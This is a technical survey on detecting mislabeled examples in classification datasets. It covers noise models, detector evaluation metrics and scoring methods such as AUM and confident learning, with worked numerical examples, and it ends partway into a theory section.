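# Benchmarking detectors of mislabeled data under uniform, asymmetric and instance-dependent label noise

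## Label errors, detectors and the main models of label noise

Label noise is the presence of wrong labels in a dataset used to train or test a classifier, a program that sorts examples into classes. For example, a photograph of a cat may carry the label "dog", or a fraudulent card payment the label "legitimate". *AQuA* (Goswami, Sanil and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate of at least 3.3% wrong labels on average across ten popular benchmark datasets, and *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020) gives a range of 8.0% to 38.5% for real-world datasets. *Classification in the Presence of Label Noise* (Frénay and Verleysen, 2014) attributes wrong labels to annotators having too little information, mistakes by experts or inexpensive non-experts, disagreement about which class is right, and data entry errors.

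Large neural networks can memorise wrong labels, and wrong labels in a test set distort comparisons between models. Researchers have therefore built detectors that rank examples by how suspect their labels look. Testing a detector requires knowing which labels are wrong, so researchers usually take a fairly clean dataset and flip some labels at random. Human annotators instead confuse similar classes and mislabel hard examples, so a detector that does well on random flips may not be the best at finding human errors.

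### What counts as a label error

Under the simplest definition, each example has one true class and is mislabeled if its recorded label differs from that class. The input itself, such as a photograph or a payment record, is intact.

Some inputs do not fully determine their class. *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* (George, Nodet and colleagues, 2024) discusses an input that belongs to one class with probability 99% and to another with probability 1%, where it is unclear whether the rarer label is an error. The paper defines a label as wrong if its true probability, given the input, falls below a chosen threshold. This definition is precise, but nobody can apply it directly because the true probability is unknown in practice. Experiments with injected errors avoid this problem because the experimenter records which labels were changed. Studies of real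 errors have to rely on a second, more careful judgment of each label.

A mislabeled example does not always look odd. Frénay and Verleysen describe errors in a border region where all classes are equally likely, so a wrong label there is neither rare nor anomalous.

### Detectors, noise scores and thresholds

A detector takes in the whole dataset, including the recorded labels, and gives each example a noise score that is higher the more suspect its label is. Some papers, including that of George and colleagues, reverse the scale and use a trust score. In *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025) have the detector flag example $i$ if its noise score $S_i$ is at least a threshold $\tau$. A lower threshold catches more errors but also flags more correct labels. Instead of a threshold, the user can set a budget, such as the 500 most suspect examples.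 Most detectors take their scores from a classifier trained on the noisy data, on the principle that wrong labels are harder to learn than right ones.

The detector has no examples of known errors to learn from, so its threshold is hard to set. This is a reason to evaluate a detector's ranking separately from its threshold. Two detectors with identical rankings will get different results if one flags 5% of the data and the other flags 30%.

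What happens to the flagged examples depends on the user:

- Removal is the simplest course, and Goswami and colleagues found it in most studies. It tolerates some false alarms as long as enough good examples remain. George and colleagues warn that it can strip out correct examples from thinly populated regions of the data, where rare and mislabeled examples look alike.
- A gentler option keeps the example and discards its label, so that a semi-supervised method (one that learns from labelled and unlabelled data together) can still use the input.
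- Relabelling replaces the label, either automatically or after a person has looked. Review by a person costs time for every flagged item, so the order of the list matters most here.

A test set is meant to measure performance fairly, so detectors are naturally used on it to find labels to review and correct. Deleting flagged test examples without review is risky because a detector built on a classifier tends to flag examples that are hard for that classifier, and the remaining test set would be too easy.

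### Four models of noise

The standard description of label noise is the transition matrix $T$. Its entry $T_{ij}$ is the probability that an example of true class $i$ carries the recorded label $j$. Each row belongs to one true class and sums to 1, and the diagonal holds the chances of a correct label. (George and colleagues put the true classes in the columns instead, so the orientation needs checking from paper to paper.)

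Take three classes of equal size, in the order cat, dog, fish, with 20% of all labels wrong. Under **uniform noise**, also called symmetric noise, every label has the same chance of being wrong and every wrong class is equally likely. With $c$ classes and noise rate $\eta$, the diagonal entries are $1-\eta$ and all the others are $\eta/(c-1)$:

$$T_{\text{uniform}}=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.1&0.1\\0.1&0.8&0.1\\0.1&0.1&0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

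Frénay and Verleysen describe uniform label noise as the flip of a biased coin followed by the roll of a fair die. The coin determines whether the label is wrong. If it is, the die, which has one face for each wrong class, determines which wrong label it gets.

**Pair-flip noise** sends all the errors of a class to a single other class. In the form that *Co-teaching* (2018) sets out, each class leaks into the next and the last leaks into the first:

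$$T_{\text{pair}}=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.2&0\\0&0.8&0.2\\0.2&0&0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

Pair-flip noise produces the same number of errors as uniform noise but distributes them differently. With 1,000 examples in each class, the examples labelled "dog" are 800 dogs, 100 cats and 100 fish under uniform noise, and 800 dogs and 200 cats under pair-flip noise. Pickler and colleagues use these two models as opposite extremes. Uniform noise puts errors in every off-diagonal cell, while pair-flip noise puts them in as few as possible.

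Both are special cases of **asymmetric noise**, in which the chance and direction of an error depend on the true class and on nothing else about the example. Song and colleagues illustrate it with a dog that people are likelier to mistake for a cat than for a fish. A matrix in that spirit, with invented numbers, is

$$T_{\text{asym}}=\begin{pmatrix}0.70&0.25&0.05\\0.25&0.70&0.05\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

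Cats and dogs are mislabeled 30% of the time and fish never, which again makes the overall noise rate 20% if the classes are of equal size. The overall rate is the average of the class rates weighted by class size, so if fish made up 80% of the data and cats and dogs 10% each, the same matrix would give a rate of 6%.

The noise rate a paper quotes can differ from the share of labels that are actually wrong. In the usual version of asymmetric noise on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten equal classes, only some classes lose labels. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) moves 40% of the labels in five classes (truck, bird, deer, cat and dog) to a partner class, so the setting called "40%" has a true rate of 20%. For uniform noise, *Mitigating Label Noise through Data Ambiguation* (2023) picks a share of the examples and draws a new label for each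 from all the classes, including the correct one. With ten classes, a nominal rate of 50% then gives a true rate of about 45%. A comparison of "40% uniform" with "40% asymmetric" can therefore mix the effect of the noise rate with that of the noise structure.

**Instance-dependent noise** drops the assumption that all members of a class run the same risk. The matrix becomes a function of the example, $T(x)$, with entries

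$$T_{ij}(x)=P(\text{recorded label } j \mid \text{true class } i,\ \text{features } x).$$

Every photograph now has its own matrix. Suppose that three quarters of the cat photographs are sharp and one quarter blurred, and that their "cat" rows are

$$\text{sharp: }(0.90,\ 0.05,\ 0.05)\qquad\text{blurred: }(0.50,\ 0.25,\ 0.25).$$

Averaged over all cats, the row is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), the same as under uniform noise, but the blurred quarter of the photographs contains 62.5% of the errors. The matrix records only how often each class is labeled as each other class, so it can look uniform even when the noise is not. Frénay and Verleysen similarly note that the overall error rate can be close to zero while errors are concentrated in particular regions of the data.

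### Statisticians' names, and two meanings of "asymmetric"

Statisticians classify missing data by what the gaps depend on, and Frénay and Verleysen adapted this scheme to wrong labels. Noise *completely at random* (NCAR) does not depend on the true class or the features. Noise *at random* (NAR) depends only on the true class. Noise *not at random* (NNAR) depends on the features as well. These correspond roughly to uniform, asymmetric and instance-dependent noise. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) gives the example of crowd labelling, where annotators' random slips are NCAR, while errors on examples that people find hard to classify are NNAR and probably harder to fix.

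Uniform, asymmetric and instance-dependent noise do not correspond exactly to NCAR, NAR and NNAR. Strictly, NCAR concerns only whether an error occurs, so a pair-flip matrix with the same rate in every row qualifies, even though the direction of the error depends on the class. Papers still classify it as NAR, as *Training Gradient Boosted Decision Trees on Tabular Data Containing Label Noise* (2024) does. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) diverges further by classifying random instance-dependent noise as NAR and reserving NNAR for an adversary who chooses the corruptions. Two models used by theorists, Massart and Tsybakov noise, are therefore NAR in that scheme, though they would be NNAR in the older one. Massart noise lets the flip rate vary between examples but keeps it below a fixed bound under one half. Tsybakov noise lets the rate come arbitrarily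 close to one half, provided that few examples are so badly affected.

"Asymmetric" causes more confusion because it has a broad and a narrow sense. Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, use it for any class-dependent noise, whatever the transition matrix. In *Detecting Corrupted Labels Without Training a Model to Predict* (2021), it means pair-flip noise, in which each class is flipped to the next. *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* (2026) also treats "asymmetric" and "pair" noise as the same. Goswami and colleagues list "asymmetric" and "class-dependent" noise as separate types, although they are the same under the broad sense. The broad sense is more useful because the narrow one already has its own name, "pair-flip". Under either usage, a result for "asymmetric noise" is hard to interpret without the transition matrix.

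### Measuring a detector

Suppose that a dataset has 100 examples, 20 of them mislabeled, and that a detector flags 25.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label wrong | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Label right | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

*Precision* is the share of flagged examples that are real errors, here 15/25, or 0.60. *Recall* is the share of errors that the detector flagged, here 15/20, or 0.75. *F1* is their harmonic mean, 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75), or 0.67, and is high only if precision and recall are both high. Precision is easier to measure in practice, since a person can check the flagged examples. Measuring recall also requires checking the unflagged examples, and Goswami and colleagues observe that experts usually see only what the detector has flagged.

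Goswami and colleagues report a weighted F1, which averages the F1 for finding wrong labels and the F1 for recognising right ones, weighted by the number of labels of each kind. The detector in the table scores 0.86. A detector that flags nothing scores 0.71, because it is correct about the 80 good labels. Across the three non-zero noise rates in their experiments (2%, 10% and 40%), flagging nothing scores 0.76 on average. A respectable-looking weighted F1 in the 0.70s may therefore reflect no detection at all.

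Unlike these figures, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (*AUROC*) does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong label gets a higher noise score than a randomly chosen right one. The example has 20 × 80 = 1,600 such pairs, and if the wrong label scores higher in 1,360 of them, the AUROC is 0.85. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC's weakness is that it counts the whole ranking, including the lowest-scoring labels, which no reviewer will reach.

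Pickler and colleagues propose a measure between the two, the *missed-error rate at a budget equal to the noise rate*. The detector flags as many examples as there are errors, and the measure is the share of errors it misses. Here the budget is 20, so if 13 of the 20 most suspect examples are real errors, the detector has missed 7 of 20, a rate of 0.35. Precision and recall are equal at this budget (both are 13/20), so one number covers both, and no detector benefits from a lucky threshold. If reviewers correct every flagged error, the rate is also the fraction of the original errors that remain after cleaning. Computing it requires the number of errors, which an experimenter knows but someone with a new dataset does not.

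Chance levels differ between these measures, and some change with the noise rate. A random detector misses 80% of the errors at a 20% noise rate but only 60% at a 40% rate, because the budget grows with the noise rate. Its precision equals the noise rate, while its AUROC stays at 0.5. A missed-error rate that falls as noise increases therefore does not by itself show that a detector copes well with heavy noise.

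### Worse scores or a different order

When label errors follow class similarity or the difficulty of the example, detectors may perform worse, and their ranking may also change. For someone choosing a detector, the change in ranking matters more. If every detector's performance drops by the same amount, a test on uniform flips overstates how well they all work but still identifies the best one.

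The usual way to compare two orderings is Spearman's rank correlation. Rank the $n$ detectors in each test, take the difference $d$ between the two ranks of each detector, and compute

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

The result is 1 if the two orders agree completely, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. The missed-error rates below are invented, and a lower rate is better.

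| Detector | Uniform noise | Harder noise, case 1 | Harder noise, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 30% | 40% |
| B | 15% | 35% | 30% |
| C | 20% | 40% | 35% |
| D | 25% | 45% | 50% |
| E | 30% | 50% | 45% |

The average missed-error rate doubles from 20% to 40% in both cases. In case 1 the order stays the same, so $\rho$ is 1. In case 2 the ranks become 3, 1, 2, 5 and 4, the squared differences add up to 8, and $\rho$ is 1 − 48/120 = 0.6. Someone who chose A because of the uniform test would then miss 40% of the errors, compared with 30% for B.

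Spearman's coefficient can be high by chance when a study compares only a handful of detectors, as is typical. With five detectors, two unrelated rankings have a coefficient of 0.6 or more in 21 of the 120 possible arrangements, about one in six. The coefficient also ignores the size of the gaps between detectors, so a swap between two that differ by a tenth of a point counts as much as a swap between two that differ by twenty points. It therefore has to be reported with the number of points lost by choosing the wrong detector, which is ten in case 2. The comparison isolates the structure of the noise only if both tests use the same realised noise rate, measure and rule for setting the threshold, because a difference in any of these could also reorder the detectors.

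## How detectors score a label

Detectors differ in what they measure, when they measure it, and what they assume about the errors. Most rely on wrong labels being harder for a classifier to learn than correct ones.

### Why networks learn correct labels first

*A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) compared how neural networks train on real data and on noise, using handwritten digits (MNIST) and photographs (CIFAR-10). The networks learned simple patterns shared by many examples before memorising individual examples. Liu, Razavian and colleagues showed the same sequence with wrong labels in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020). They trained a standard image network, ResNet-34, on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped at random. Early in training, the network predicted the true class for many of the mislabeled photographs, but later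 it predicted their wrong labels.

The network outputs a vector of class probabilities $\hat p$, and the recorded label is a vector $y$ with a 1 for the recorded class and 0 elsewhere. Training adjusts the network to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which penalizes giving the recorded label a low probability. The label affects each adjustment only through the difference $\hat p - y$.

For example, a new network might start training on ten similar photographs of cats, eight labelled "cat", one "dog" and one "fish", with a predicted probability of 1/3 for each class. Each correct label pushes the "cat" output up with strength 2/3, and each wrong label pushes it down with strength 1/3. The upward pushes total 5.3 and the downward pushes total 0.7, so the prediction moves towards "cat" for all ten photographs, including the two mislabeled ones.

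Once the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9, the two wrong labels outweigh the eight correct ones. The correct labels now push up with only 0.1 each, or 0.8 in total, while the wrong labels push down with 0.9 each, or 1.8 in total. The two sides balance at a probability of 0.8, the share of correct labels, and training would settle there if the photographs were identical. Real photographs differ in incidental details, and a large network can use those details to fit each wrong label separately, which is what memorisation means here.

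Liu and colleagues proved that this also happens in a linear classifier with two classes, if the data have many dimensions and the classes are compact enough. Their proof assumes uniform flips. The argument also requires correct labels to outnumber wrong ones among similar examples. If six of the ten cats were labeled "dog", the network would learn early in training that they are dogs.

### Loss and margin at one checkpoint

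The simplest noise score is the loss at a single checkpoint, a saved state of the model during training. For an example with recorded label $\tilde y$ it is

$$S=-\log \hat p_{\tilde y}.$$

Ranking labels by high loss gives the same order as ranking them by low self-confidence. For example, a label with a self-confidence of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11, and one at 0.05 has a loss of 3.0.

Co-teaching uses the loss as a score during training. It trains two networks side by side, and in each batch, each network selects the examples with the smallest losses for the other to learn from. DivideMix, which also trains two networks, fits two bell curves to the losses and treats the high-loss group as mislabeled.

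The choice of checkpoint matters because the network has learned little early in training and eventually memorises the label errors. Even at the best checkpoint, correctly labelled but unusual examples also have high losses. Liu and colleagues point out that small-loss selection therefore favours easy examples, and that the selected set may lack the variety needed to perform well on new data.

The margin compares the recorded label with its strongest competitor. Using the network's raw scores $z$ (logits, which a function called softmax turns into probabilities), it is

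$$S=\max_{k\neq\tilde y} z_k - z_{\tilde y}=\log\frac{\max_{k\neq\tilde y}\hat p_k}{\hat p_{\tilde y}}.$$

The margin is positive when the model gives another class a higher probability than the recorded label. With two classes, it ranks examples exactly as the loss does, but with more classes the rankings can differ. Suppose one photograph has a self-confidence of 0.40 and another class at 0.55. A second photograph has a self-confidence of 0.30, with the rest spread over three classes at 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20. The loss ranks the second photograph as more suspect because its self-confidence is lower. The margin ranks the first as more suspect (0.32 against −0.18) because it is the only one where another class has a higher probability than the recorded label.

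Kuan and Mueller (2022), in *Model-Agnostic Label Quality Scoring to Detect Real-World Label Errors*, compute the margin from probabilities instead of logits and reverse its sign. They note that the margin suits errors in which one class in the dataset has replaced another. In some real errors, no available label is right, as with a photograph of a shoe in a collection of animals. For these they propose dividing self-confidence by the entropy of the predicted probabilities, which measures how evenly the probabilities are spread. The shoe's probabilities should be spread out, giving it a low quality score.

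Kuan and Mueller also test a class adjustment, which subtracts each class's average self-confidence from the model's probabilities for that class before scoring. Without it, if the model generally gives a class low probabilities, correct labels from that class can fill the top of the list of suspected errors.

### In-sample and out-of-sample scores

A model can score an example that was in its training data (in-sample) or one that was not (out-of-sample). In-sample scoring takes a single training run, but the model may have memorised the label it is scoring. In-sample methods therefore rely on the early phase of training, before the model has memorised much.

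Out-of-sample scoring uses cross-validation so that each example is scored by a model that was not trained on its label. With five folds, the user splits the data into five parts and trains five models, each on four parts. Each model then scores the part left out of its training. This takes five training runs instead of one, and each model is trained on only 80% of the data.

Cross-validation stops a model from memorising the label under test, but not from learning mistakes that recur across the dataset. If annotators labelled many huskies "wolf", each model learns the confusion from the huskies in its training folds and applies it to those in the held-out fold. Pickler and colleagues found that out-of-sample scoring did not consistently improve detection.

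### Signals averaged over training

Averaging a label's score over many epochs (passes through the training data) makes the choice of checkpoint less important. *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking* (Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) plots the margins of one correctly labeled and one mislabeled CIFAR-10 example during training. The two curves cross several times, but their running averages stay apart after the first few epochs.

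The table shows a hypothetical example, a photograph of a cat labelled "dog", over three epochs. By the third epoch, the network has memorised the wrong label.

| Epoch | P(cat) | P(dog) | P(fish) | Loss | Margin | Prediction differs from label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 1.39 | 0.88 | yes |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 1.90 | 1.67 | yes |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.05 | −3.17 | no |
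| Average | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.07 | 1.11 | −0.21 | 2 of 3 |

The loss at the last epoch is 0.05, which would place this error among the cleanest labels. Detectors can summarise the whole history in several ways:

- **Mean loss** averages the loss column. A method called O2U-Net uses this score, which is 1.11 here.
- **Mean margin** averages the margin column and gives −0.21. The very confident third epoch outweighs the other two, because a margin has no upper or lower limit.
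- **Disagreement count** is the number of epochs in which the predicted class differs from the recorded label, here two out of three. The count ignores how confident each prediction was, so one extreme epoch cannot dominate it, but many examples can end up with the same score.
- **Averaged-probability margin** first averages the probabilities and then computes one margin from them, log(0.48/0.45), or 0.06. The score is still positive because a single epoch can add at most 1 to the sum of a class's probabilities, however confident the prediction.

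Pickler and colleagues proposed the averaged-probability margin. SELF, a similar earlier method, keeps a moving average of the probabilities and removes an example if its recorded label is not the top class. That amounts to flagging every example whose averaged-probability margin is above zero.

Late Stopping counts the epochs before the model first predicts the recorded label. CTRL divides training into up to four windows and, within each recorded class, groups examples with similar losses. An example's noise score is the number of windows in which it falls into a high-loss group, so many examples tie on this score as well.

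#### AUM and its artificial class

The best-known detector based on mean margin is the area under the margin, or AUM, of Pleiss and colleagues. They subtract the strongest competitor from the recorded label, so a low value is suspect:

$$\text{AUM}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(z^{(t)}_{\tilde y}-\max_{k\neq\tilde y}z^{(t)}_k\Big),$$

where $T$ is the number of epochs. Consider a bird labelled "dog". Its own label pushes the network towards "dog", while the correctly labelled birds push it towards "bird", so its "dog" score stays well below its "bird" score for most of training. A dog of an uncommon breed is also hard to learn, but the other dogs support its label, and its "dog" score eventually rises above the rest. AUM is meant to separate these two cases.

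AUM values have no fixed scale. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, up to 40% of the correct labels had a negative AUM when 40% of all labels were wrong, so zero is not a usable threshold. Pleiss and colleagues set the threshold by adding errors of their own:

1. Choose a random subset of the training data and assign it to a new class that does not exist. With $N$ examples and $c$ classes the subset has $N/(c+1)$ members, about 4,090 for 45,000 CIFAR-10 images.
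2. Train a network with one extra output for the invented class, stop before the first reduction in the learning rate (the size of the training steps), and compute every example's AUM.
3. Find the 99th percentile of the AUM values in the invented class.
4. Flag every other example whose AUM is at or below that value.
5. Repeat with a different subset, so that the examples used in step 1 also get a verdict.

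The network can fit the invented class only by memorising it, so the examples assigned to it should behave like mislabeled ones. Using a new class also avoids accidentally correcting an error, which could happen if labels were chosen at random from the existing classes. Each network trains for about half the usual time, so the two together take roughly as long as one normal run.

The threshold works only if real errors resemble these artificial ones, and Pleiss and colleagues show how pair-flip noise breaks this assumption. Suppose that 40% of birds are labelled "dog" and that the network's probabilities match these frequencies. A bird then gets about 0.6 for "bird" and 0.4 for "dog", so under their sign convention a mislabelled bird has a margin of log(0.4/0.6), or about −0.4. With ten real classes, the invented class takes about 1/11 of the probability, so a bird assigned to it has a margin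 of about −1.8. The threshold is therefore far below the margins of the real errors, and the detector misses many of them. The ranking could still be good, since correctly labelled birds have a margin of about +0.4.

### Confident learning

The detectors described so far score each example separately. Confident learning, developed by Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) in *Confident Learning*, first estimates how many errors of each kind there are and then looks for that many. It needs only the recorded labels and a table of predicted probabilities, normally out-of-sample, from any classifier. Northcutt and colleagues assume asymmetric noise in the broad sense.

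In an invented example of the procedure, six photographs are labeled "cat" and four "dog", and the model tends to give dogs low probabilities.

| Photograph | Recorded label | P(cat) | P(dog) | Counted as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | cat | 0.95 | 0.05 | cat |
| B | cat | 0.95 | 0.05 | cat |
| C | cat | 0.90 | 0.10 | cat |
| D | cat | 0.90 | 0.10 | cat |
| E | cat | 0.70 | 0.30 | neither |
| F | cat | 0.40 | 0.60 | dog |
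| G | dog | 0.42 | 0.58 | dog |
| H | dog | 0.48 | 0.52 | dog |
| I | dog | 0.55 | 0.45 | dog |
| J | dog | 0.95 | 0.05 | cat |

**Class thresholds.** The threshold $t_j$ for class $j$ is the average self-confidence of the examples labeled $j$. For "cat" it is the mean of the first six values of P(cat), which is 0.80. For "dog" it is the mean of the last four values of P(dog), which is 0.40.

**Count matrix.** Confident learning counts each example towards a class if its probability for that class reaches the threshold. If an example reaches several thresholds, the most probable of those classes gets it, and if it reaches none, it stays out of the count, as photograph E does. With recorded labels in the rows and inferred true classes in the columns, both in the order cat, dog, the count matrix is

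$$C=\begin{pmatrix}4&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix}.$$

Photograph I shows why each class has its own threshold. The model gives "cat" a slightly higher probability than "dog", so a rule that flags every disagreement between prediction and label would flag this photograph. But 0.45 is a fairly high probability of "dog" for this model, so confident learning accepts the label.

**Estimated joint distribution.** Because some examples stay out of the count, the next step scales each row up to the number of examples with that label, $n_i$, and divides by the size of the dataset, $n$:

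$$\hat Q_{ij}=\frac{n_i}{n}\cdot\frac{C_{ij}}{\sum_k C_{ik}},\qquad \hat Q=\begin{pmatrix}0.48&0.12\\0.10&0.30\end{pmatrix}.$$

The off-diagonal entries add up to an estimated noise rate of 22%. Dividing each of them by its column total gives the flip rate for that true class. An estimated 42% of the photographs are dogs, and 12% of all photographs are dogs labeled "cat", so the flip rate for dogs is 12/42, or about 29%. For cats it is 10/58, or about 17%.

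**Pruning.** The simplest option is to flag the off-diagonal examples in the count matrix, F and J. The other two main options treat $\hat Q$ as a set of quotas:

- *Prune by class* adds up the estimated errors in each row and flags that many examples with the lowest self-confidence. Here the quotas are 1.2 photographs labelled "cat" and 1.0 labelled "dog". Rounded to one each, they again select F and J.
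- *Prune by noise rate* fills a separate quota for every pair of recorded label and true class. It takes the examples for which the probability of the supposed true class exceeds that of the recorded label by the most.

With two classes both rules rank the examples identically, but with three or more they can select different ones. MIT's lecture notes *Label Errors and Confident Learning* give an example with 100 photographs of dogs, foxes and cows, in which an estimated ten of those labelled "dog" are foxes. Pruning by noise rate selects ten fox-like photographs with that label. If another four were estimated to be cows, it would also select four cow-like ones, whereas pruning by class would select the 14 with the lowest self-confidence, whatever they resembled.

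Northcutt and colleagues prove that the count matrix finds exactly the label errors under certain conditions. Members of a class must receive its label more often than members of any other class do. The model's probabilities may be wrong for every example, but not by enough to put one on the wrong side of a threshold. In one of their examples, a dog labelled "fox" should have a probability of 0.9 for "dog" and the threshold is 0.8, so the model can underestimate that probability by just under 0.1.

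Instance-dependent noise violates the assumption behind this proof. If annotators mislabel mainly blurred photos of cats, the quota for cats may still be right on average, but most of the errors are in the photos where the model's probabilities are least reliable.

Confident learning also complicates comparisons in which every detector must return the same number of examples. It first divides the data into flagged and unflagged examples and then ranks the flagged ones, so the method itself determines the length of the list. If a benchmark requires a longer list, the remaining examples have to be chosen in some other way.

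### Voting among neighbours and using pre-trained models

A detector can also work without training a classifier on the noisy labels. SimiFeat, from *Detecting Corrupted Labels Without Training a Model to Predict*, compares each label with the labels of similar examples. A feature extractor, usually a network trained beforehand on other data or without labels, turns each image into a list of numbers so that similar images lie close together. SimiFeat finds each example's ten nearest neighbours and calculates the share of each label among these eleven examples. It then decides in one of two ways whether the example is mislabeled.

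The voting version flags an example if its label differs from the most common label in the group. It does this 21 times on randomly altered copies of the images and keeps the majority result.

The ranking version scores how well the recorded label fits the label shares $q$, using cosine similarity, which here is the share of the recorded label divided by the length of the vector $q$. The paper gives an example with three classes:

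| Label shares in the group | Recorded label | Share of that label | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.40, 0.00 | class 1 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| 0.60, 0.40, 0.00 | class 2 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 | class 1 | 0.34 | 0.59 |

Only the second label is wrong. The third looks most suspect if we consider only the share of neighbours with the same label, because its neighbours' labels are mixed. Cosine similarity accounts for the mixture and ranks the second as most suspect. SimiFeat uses only the features and labels to estimate how many labels are wrong in each recorded class. It then ranks the examples in that class and flags that number, starting with the most suspect.

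SimiFeat assumes that close neighbours have the same true class and the same transition matrix. It therefore allows noise to vary across the dataset, as instance-dependent noise does, if the noise changes little within each neighbourhood. Its vote among neighbours fails if annotators have mislabeled most of a neighbourhood in the same way, for example a group of nearly identical husky images all labeled "wolf".

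With more neighbours, the vote depends less on chance, but the neighbours are less likely to all belong to one class. The paper illustrates this with two classes and a flip rate of at most 40%. Suppose that an example and its five nearest neighbours all share a true class 80% of the time. Using 20 neighbours instead of five then raises the guaranteed accuracy only if all 20 share the class at least 53% of the time.

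The quality of the features therefore matters greatly. One extractor in the paper is CLIP, a vision-language model pre-trained to match images with text. With its features, 64% of CIFAR-10 images had the same true class as all their neighbours, but only 20% of CIFAR-100 images did. An extractor trained on the correct labels of CIFAR-10 reached 99% on that dataset and 0.2% on CIFAR-100.

Newer detectors use vision-language models more directly. Pickler and colleagues describe CLIPCleaner and similar methods as checking for a mismatch in meaning between an image and its text. A pre-trained model has an advantage over a classifier trained on the noisy data because it cannot have memorised errors in labels it was not trained on. But it may have learned little about a specialised field such as industrial sensor readings. Pickler and colleagues exclude these detectors from their benchmark because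 the detectors draw on outside data, which would make it harder to tell whether a good result came from the scoring rule or the pre-trained model.

Detectors can also compute the older scores from pre-trained features. The SimiFeat paper trained a single classification layer on fixed CLIP features and ran confident learning and other detectors on the layer's output. Comparing SimiFeat using CLIP features with confident learning using a network trained from scratch would mix the effect of the detector with that of the features.

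### Influence and gradient scores

Another family of detectors examines how an example affects training. *Self-influence* estimates how much including an example in the training data changes the model's prediction for that example. If the model predicts "dog" for a photograph only because it was in the training data with the label "dog", no other example supports the label. George and colleagues describe two ways to estimate influence. Influence functions approximate the effect of giving an example slightly more weight in a trained model. TracIn uses the gradient of the example's loss, which determines the direction and size of the adjustment to the model, at several checkpoints.

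Gradient-based scores correlate with the loss. In the last layer of a network, an example's gradient is its feature vector multiplied by $\hat p-y$, the difference that drives early learning. Low self-confidence makes both this difference and the loss large, so examples with high losses tend to have large gradients.

AGRA uses the direction of the gradient instead of its size. It computes the cosine similarity between one example's gradient and the average gradient of a random batch that excludes it. A value near zero or below means the example would push the model in a different direction from the batch. This works if most labels in the batch are correct. Under pair-flip noise, all the mislabeled examples of a class have the same wrong label, so their gradients partly reinforce one another in the batch average.

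### Two ways to take detectors apart

Published detectors usually differ in several respects at once, which makes it hard to tell why one beats another. Pickler and colleagues divide a detector into three choices: whether to score in-sample or out-of-sample, how to measure disagreement between prediction and label, and how to combine the measurements from different epochs. The table classifies several in-sample methods by the last two choices. For example, Dataset Cartography averages self-confidence over training, and Wrong Event counts disagreements.

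| Measure of disagreement | Last epoch only | Mean over epochs | Computed from averaged probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | Co-teaching, DivideMix | O2U-Net | Dataset Cartography |
| Margin | no earlier method | AUM | no earlier method |
| Prediction differs from label | not tested | Wrong Event | SELF |

The empty cells suggested new detectors, including the averaged-probability margin. The scheme also allows controlled comparisons. O2U-Net and AUM, for instance, both average over epochs, so under the same training settings, any difference between their scores comes from O2U-Net using the loss and AUM using the margin. Confident learning does not fit the scheme neatly because its thresholds and quotas depend on whole classes rather than single examples.

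George and colleagues use four building blocks that also cover models other than neural networks:

- the *base model*, such as a network, a nearest-neighbour classifier or a set of decision trees
- the *probe*, which is the quantity measured for each example, such as its loss, margin or gradient
- the *ensemble strategy*, which supplies several versions of the model, either by training on different subsets of the data or by taking successive stages of one training run
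- the *aggregation*, which combines the measurements into one score, for example by a sum, a majority vote or a measure of how much they vary.

In these terms, AUM consists of a network, a margin, a series of training stages and a sum. Replacing the network with gradient-boosted trees, a model that adds small decision trees one after another, gives a version of AUM for tabular data. In this version, the successive trees replace epochs as the training stages.

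None of the four blocks describes the noise. George and colleagues chose detectors that make no explicit assumption about its structure, but they point out that the detectors implicitly assume the base model behaves differently on wrong and right labels. They expect this assumption to fail when the noise is too heavy for the model to find the regularities in the data, or when the type of model used cannot capture the structure of the noise.

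## Theory: why uniform flips are the easiest errors to find

Most detectors compare a label with a trained model's predictions, and the kind of noise affects how much those predictions differ between right and wrong labels. Suppose each example has one true class and the model has learned the distribution of the noisy labels exactly. For a photograph of a cat, the model then gives each class the probability that a cat receives that label. These probabilities form the "cat" row of the transition matrix.

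### The gap between the true class and a wrong label

With ten classes and 20% noise, the true class gets a probability of 0.8 under both uniform and pair-flip noise. Under uniform noise, nine wrong classes share the other 0.2, so each gets 0.022. Under pair-flip noise, one wrong class gets the whole 0.2. The log-odds gap is the logarithm of the true class's probability divided by that of the wrong label. With $c$ classes and noise rate $\eta$ it is

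$$g_{\text{uniform}}=\log\frac{(1-\eta)(c-1)}{\eta},\qquad g_{\text{pair}}=\log\frac{1-\eta}{\eta}.$$

The two gaps differ by $\log(c-1)$ at every noise rate. The difference is 2.2 for ten classes and 4.6 for 100. For two classes it is zero, because uniform and pair-flip noise are then identical.

| Noise (ten classes) | True class | Wrong label | Log-odds gap | AUROC with imperfect scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
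| Uniform, 20% | 0.80 | 0.022 | 3.6 | 0.99 |
| Pair-flip, 20% | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.4 | 0.84 |
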